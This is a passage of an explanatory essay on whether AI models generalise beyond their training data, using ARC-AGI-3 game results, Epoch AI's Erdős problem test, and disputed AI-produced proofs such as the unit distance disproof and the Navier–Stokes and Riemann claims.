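The set-up is general-purpose, so most of the credit belongs to the model, as it did when agents wrote their own generators for Brainfuck. But these games were already public when Anthropic developed Opus 5, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model handles new puzzles than a score on secret games would be. Human testers also had no computer to write programs on.

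### What ARC Prize concluded about Astra

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need to explore more than people, even in games the systems could solve.

Astra's notes help explain the result. It recorded the games in its own shorthand, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" stood for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Astra wrote down rules it could use to plan, whereas Opus 4.7 had seen the effects of its actions but hadn't built a usable model of the game.

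ARC Prize concluded that Astra had met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, which was to figure out how a new environment works and achieve goals in it without specific instructions. It does not call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and ARC Prize points out that the real world is far more complex and open-ended.

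Astra was expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if that run covered all 110 games outside the public set, it cost $171 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers a basic rate of about $13 per game attempted.

Chollet's assessment of language models has changed more than his definition of intelligence. In a 2024 podcast, he called them a dead end for reaching AGI and said OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He helped review ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which describes the model as meaningful progress towards generalisation. But in December 2024 he proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Astra's score means that one kind of task no longer meets that description, and ARC Prize may or may not be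 able to find another. Its candidates include open-ended innovation, which Case and Danger name as the subject of ARC-AGI-4.

### General skill or practice?

Under the same kind of minimal harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. Models may have become better at handling new situations in general, or their developers may have trained them on many small puzzle games. Such training is practical with reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the model has won.

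Counting actions cannot distinguish these explanations. Chollet's definition includes all the experience behind a skill, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only a model's actions in the game itself. Suppose a developer had trained a model on 100,000 invented games. The model might then need 20 actions where a person needs 40, yet have learned far less from each game it had played. The human testers also had past experience, in many cases with video games, but they had surely played fewer than 100,000 games.

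The most useful evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games designed by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data specific to such games.

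Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty at all, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He is right that two games prove little, but the difference in overall gains is stronger evidence. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that Opus 5 made some general progress and a larger gain specific to ARC-AGI-3 and similar games.

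GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the same organisation designed both tests to require only basic concepts. Lost memory and the harsh scoring rule explain part of this gap, but Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games when it kept its memory. What it had learned about grids did not fully carry over to games. TNW also reports that Astra, despite its jump on ARC-AGI-3, scored 61 on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, the same as the model it replaced. This is evidence that Astra did not improve as much at everything, but it could still have become better at new games, since the index covers different abilities from ARC-AGI-3.

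However, neither explanation based on practice accounts for the gain from OpenAI's two settings, which required no training. Astra also could not have simply recalled solutions to the semi-private games unless they had leaked. At the least, it learned something that applies to games whose rules it had not seen.

A better test would use a format that did not exist when developers trained the model, but a benchmark's release date alone does not guarantee this. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. ARC-AGI-3 came out that month, so Argon's pretraining data could have included little discussion of the finished benchmark. But ARC Prize had shown an early version in 2025, and a developer can add practice games in later training without changing the cutoff.

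A developer could test the question more directly by training two copies of a model, one of them without puzzle games, and giving both a set of unfamiliar games. If the copy without practice did nearly as well, the skill would have to come from something more general. If it did much worse, the developer could add more varied games to the other copy's training and test it on tasks less and less like those games. Sufficiently varied practice may itself produce a general skill, as it did for the small networks that learned an abstract pattern. Ning expects something like this and compares it to coding, where models first mastered a few standard tests and only later became useful for a wider range of work.

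## Have models solved research problems whose answers were not in their data?

Puzzle designers know the answers to their puzzles, and developers can train models on similar ones. An open research problem has no known answer, so a model that solves it cannot be repeating one. A solution is strong evidence of reasoning beyond the data if four things are true:

- The problem was still open.
- The solution is correct.
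- No person supplied the key idea.
- The literature did not already contain the method in nearly finished form.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that he marks a problem as open when he personally knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This was useful, but a system that paraphrases its sources would do the same.

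A solution can rely on known methods to varying degrees. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum of contamination. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it combines known techniques in ways that can amount to real research.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model at OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous problem he had posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that for large enough n, the number of pairs would always be below n^1.01,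 or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. The model constructed arrangements that exceed one such power for infinitely many values of n.

The proof extends Erdős's method. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a circle of radius √65 around any point passes through 16 other grid points, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, each point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4, so n points have about 8n such pairs. 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying it by another suitable prime, 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But each new prime also makes the circle larger, so the grid needs more points, and the number of pairs grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1.

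A grid point (a, b) can also stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, since it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and factorisations like this produce the extra neighbours. Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes. The model kept a fixed set of primes and used an endless sequence of larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. If f measures the size of the system, the construction has at most A^f points, and each has at least B^f neighbours on average, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. The number of pairs is then at least

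½ × n^(1 + log B / log A)

If A were 1,000 and B were 2, for example, the exponent would be about 1.1. Keeping B above 1 is the hard part, because in most sequences of number systems the points thin out too quickly as the systems grow. The model used infinite class field towers, which are sequences that avoid this problem and that number theorists already knew existed.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and rewrote it in a few pages in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Their simplest version gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which is enough to refute the conjecture. One of them, Will Sawin, later raised the exponent to about 1.014. Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that the best known upper bound is still 4/3, so the true exponent is not yet known.

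Computers have also checked the argument. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of 14,831 lines that assumes two published theorems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another version, of 1.2 million lines, that derives the background theory from first principles.

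OpenAI (2026) says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or build software to guide its search for a proof. The company tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. The model wrote the proof in one go, and people then used Codex to improve the presentation. Outsiders cannot verify this account, but no mathematician has claimed to have supplied the idea.

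### How new was the idea?

The mathematicians who studied the proof agree that most of its parts were already in the literature. Other researchers had used class field towers to build codes and pack spheres, and the technique for finding enough numbers of absolute value 1 resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new step in this setting was letting the number systems grow without limit. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts, if asked to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time spent studying the model's, but she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

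Experts also had a reason to reject this route. Sawin explains that for any single number system the method gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, had thought of using larger and larger number systems but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He warns that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

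Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and noticed that the model mostly looked for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was less impressed when he learned that the result was a counterexample that generalises Erdős's construction, but he still considers the generalisation highly non-trivial.

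This result is hard to explain as paraphrase, because the texts that discussed the problem mostly supported the opposite conclusion. It also meets part of Roitblat's standard for insight, since the model solved a problem with no known answer by representing it in a new way, although the new representation extended an old one. Wood also notes that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work. Readers would assume that a human author didn't know that work, but a model has probably been trained on it.

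### How often do models succeed?

A single success is weak evidence of how reliably models can do research. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians who checked the proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models on lists of problems, only some of which they solved. When OpenAI announced ten more results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

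The research organisation Epoch AI therefore published its list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, requiring that a solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

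Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved five of the problems at least once, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
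| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems and solved none. If its successes had been luck, with the same chance on every problem, that chance would have been about 7%, and ten successes in ten attempts at problems 74 and 126 would have been almost impossible. Apparently, Astra could solve some problems reliably but had little or no chance of solving most of them. The Lean requirement may have hidden other successes, since a model can find a correct argument but the money can run out before it formalises the background theory.

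Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. A September score is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest internal models could do a month later.

Two other projects report their failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean, and it resolved nine. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but never published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, thirty referees judged 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing their source, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

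### Proofs that few people can follow

OpenAI's biggest release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The ratio of about one group to eleven problems is not a success rate, because a group can contain several papers and some report only partial progress.

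The strength of the evidence differs from paper to paper. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the others may contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that an independent advisory group helped with the form of the release but did not endorse the findings. When the papers appeared, mathematicians had not yet confirmed claims such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of efficient computation. OpenAI also withheld its prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate them. His objection concerns how the model found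 the proofs, which does not affect whether a Lean proof is valid.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had claimed a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI claims to prove that it can if an outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows.

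The claim is probably correct, though its review is unfinished. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but its rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years and generally accepted before it considers a prize. In October, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the 166-page paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If they did, the Lean check does not show whether the written argument is sound.

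Lean also checks only the exact statement it is given. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about the ten August results, none of which had been peer reviewed at the time. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. A proof can also pass Lean's check without anyone understanding its ideas. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult for people to gain any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. This makes the proof's novelty hard to judge, because people have to understand an argument before they can compare it with earlier work.

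### Who supplied the ideas?

The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence of independent discovery than the unit distance proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work. The pair had also kept their drafts in Codex, an OpenAI product. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication, and that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training, but outsiders cannot check these claims.

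OpenAI says the project began on 1 September, after rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been resolved. Such a rumour helps even someone who knows nothing about the solution, because it shows which problems are worth a large effort. Something similar happened after the August results. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two other models reached one of the same results in ordinary chats once people asked them the question.

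The most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also had the most human help. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day after running several independent checkers. Alpöge had guided Claude for months. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his account, he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The answer was certainly not in Claude's training data, but nobody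 can yet say how to divide the credit.

In laboratory science, it can be even harder to separate a model's contribution from what people told it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen said it had already been studying the system and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude was given part of the discovery in its prompt. The enzyme system may still be new to science, but the case is poor evidence that the model worked it out.

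### Recombination, search or reasoning?

Search with a checker could alone explain some of the models' successes better than others. It fits problems whose solution is an object that a computer can test. In July, for example, Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra, and said he had discovered it using Claude. Search fits the unit distance proof less well, because that proof concerns an infinite family of arrangements, and no simple program could have shown halfway through that larger number systems were worth pursuing. The model had to judge this itself, at least well enough to continue.

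Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also commented on the proof, suggests a way to measure how much judgement a proof requires. He imagines giving an expert a series of yes-or-no hints until the expert can complete the proof. If k hints are enough and the remaining work takes time t, someone without hints could try every combination, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

Ten hints leave 1,024 combinations to try, while forty leave about a trillion. A machine can find a proof that needs few hints by trying many combinations, even if it is poor at judging which are promising, but to find one that needs many it must rule out most routes without trying them. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed only a short series of hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He thinks that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier solution of a related problem would have needed a much longer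 series, because it brought several surprising ideas into the field. He calls this wild speculation, and he expects AI to produce proofs that are harder to dismiss in this way.

A second reading is that the models recombine known methods, which is largely accurate for the unit distance proof and for other results. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no similar groundwork for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is far off. If models soon prove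 the mass gap too, this reading will look much weaker.

But a model can reason by recombining what it has learned. The word-pair model recombined words without checking whether the result made sense, and combining mathematical techniques that way mostly gives false or useless results. To combine class field towers with a question about points in a plane, the model had to work out which properties the towers needed and prove that they had them. If reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, the proof is an example of it. The model was a reasoning model, though, so its success does not show that imitating text would have been enough without the later training.

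A critic can adopt a stricter test that requires a new theory or an idea with no close precedent, but most human research would fail it, and most published mathematicians have not passed it either. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often arrange existing ideas in a new way, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Gowers said he would have recommended the unit distance paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

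These results barely test other abilities of human mathematicians, such as choosing which questions matter, inventing definitions and building theories over many years. It is also unclear how far the models' success extends beyond mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability does not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

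### Testing a model on later discoveries

Another way to rule out copying is to test a model whose training text ends before a discovery. The Epoch test does this, though the gap is short. The models' published cutoffs were no later than June 2026, and no proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known in August. The models had no internet access during the test, only a library of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

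A cutoff a few months before the discovery excludes the answer, but other people may already have published most of the necessary ideas, as they had for the unit distance problem. A longer gap would be a harder test. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1905, give it the experimental results on the photoelectric effect, and see whether it proposes that light consists of particles. This would directly test Roitblat's example of a new representation, with a human achievement for comparison.

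A failure in this experiment might only show that the model had too little data, since much less text survives from before 1905 than developers use today. A success could come from a later edition or a modern footnote that had slipped into the training data. The experimenters would also know the answer and, like Clever Hans's questioners, might unintentionally reveal it through the evidence they choose or the way they word the prompt. To guard against this, people who don't know which discovery is being tested could prepare the prompts, and the test could include questions that physicists of the time pursued without success.
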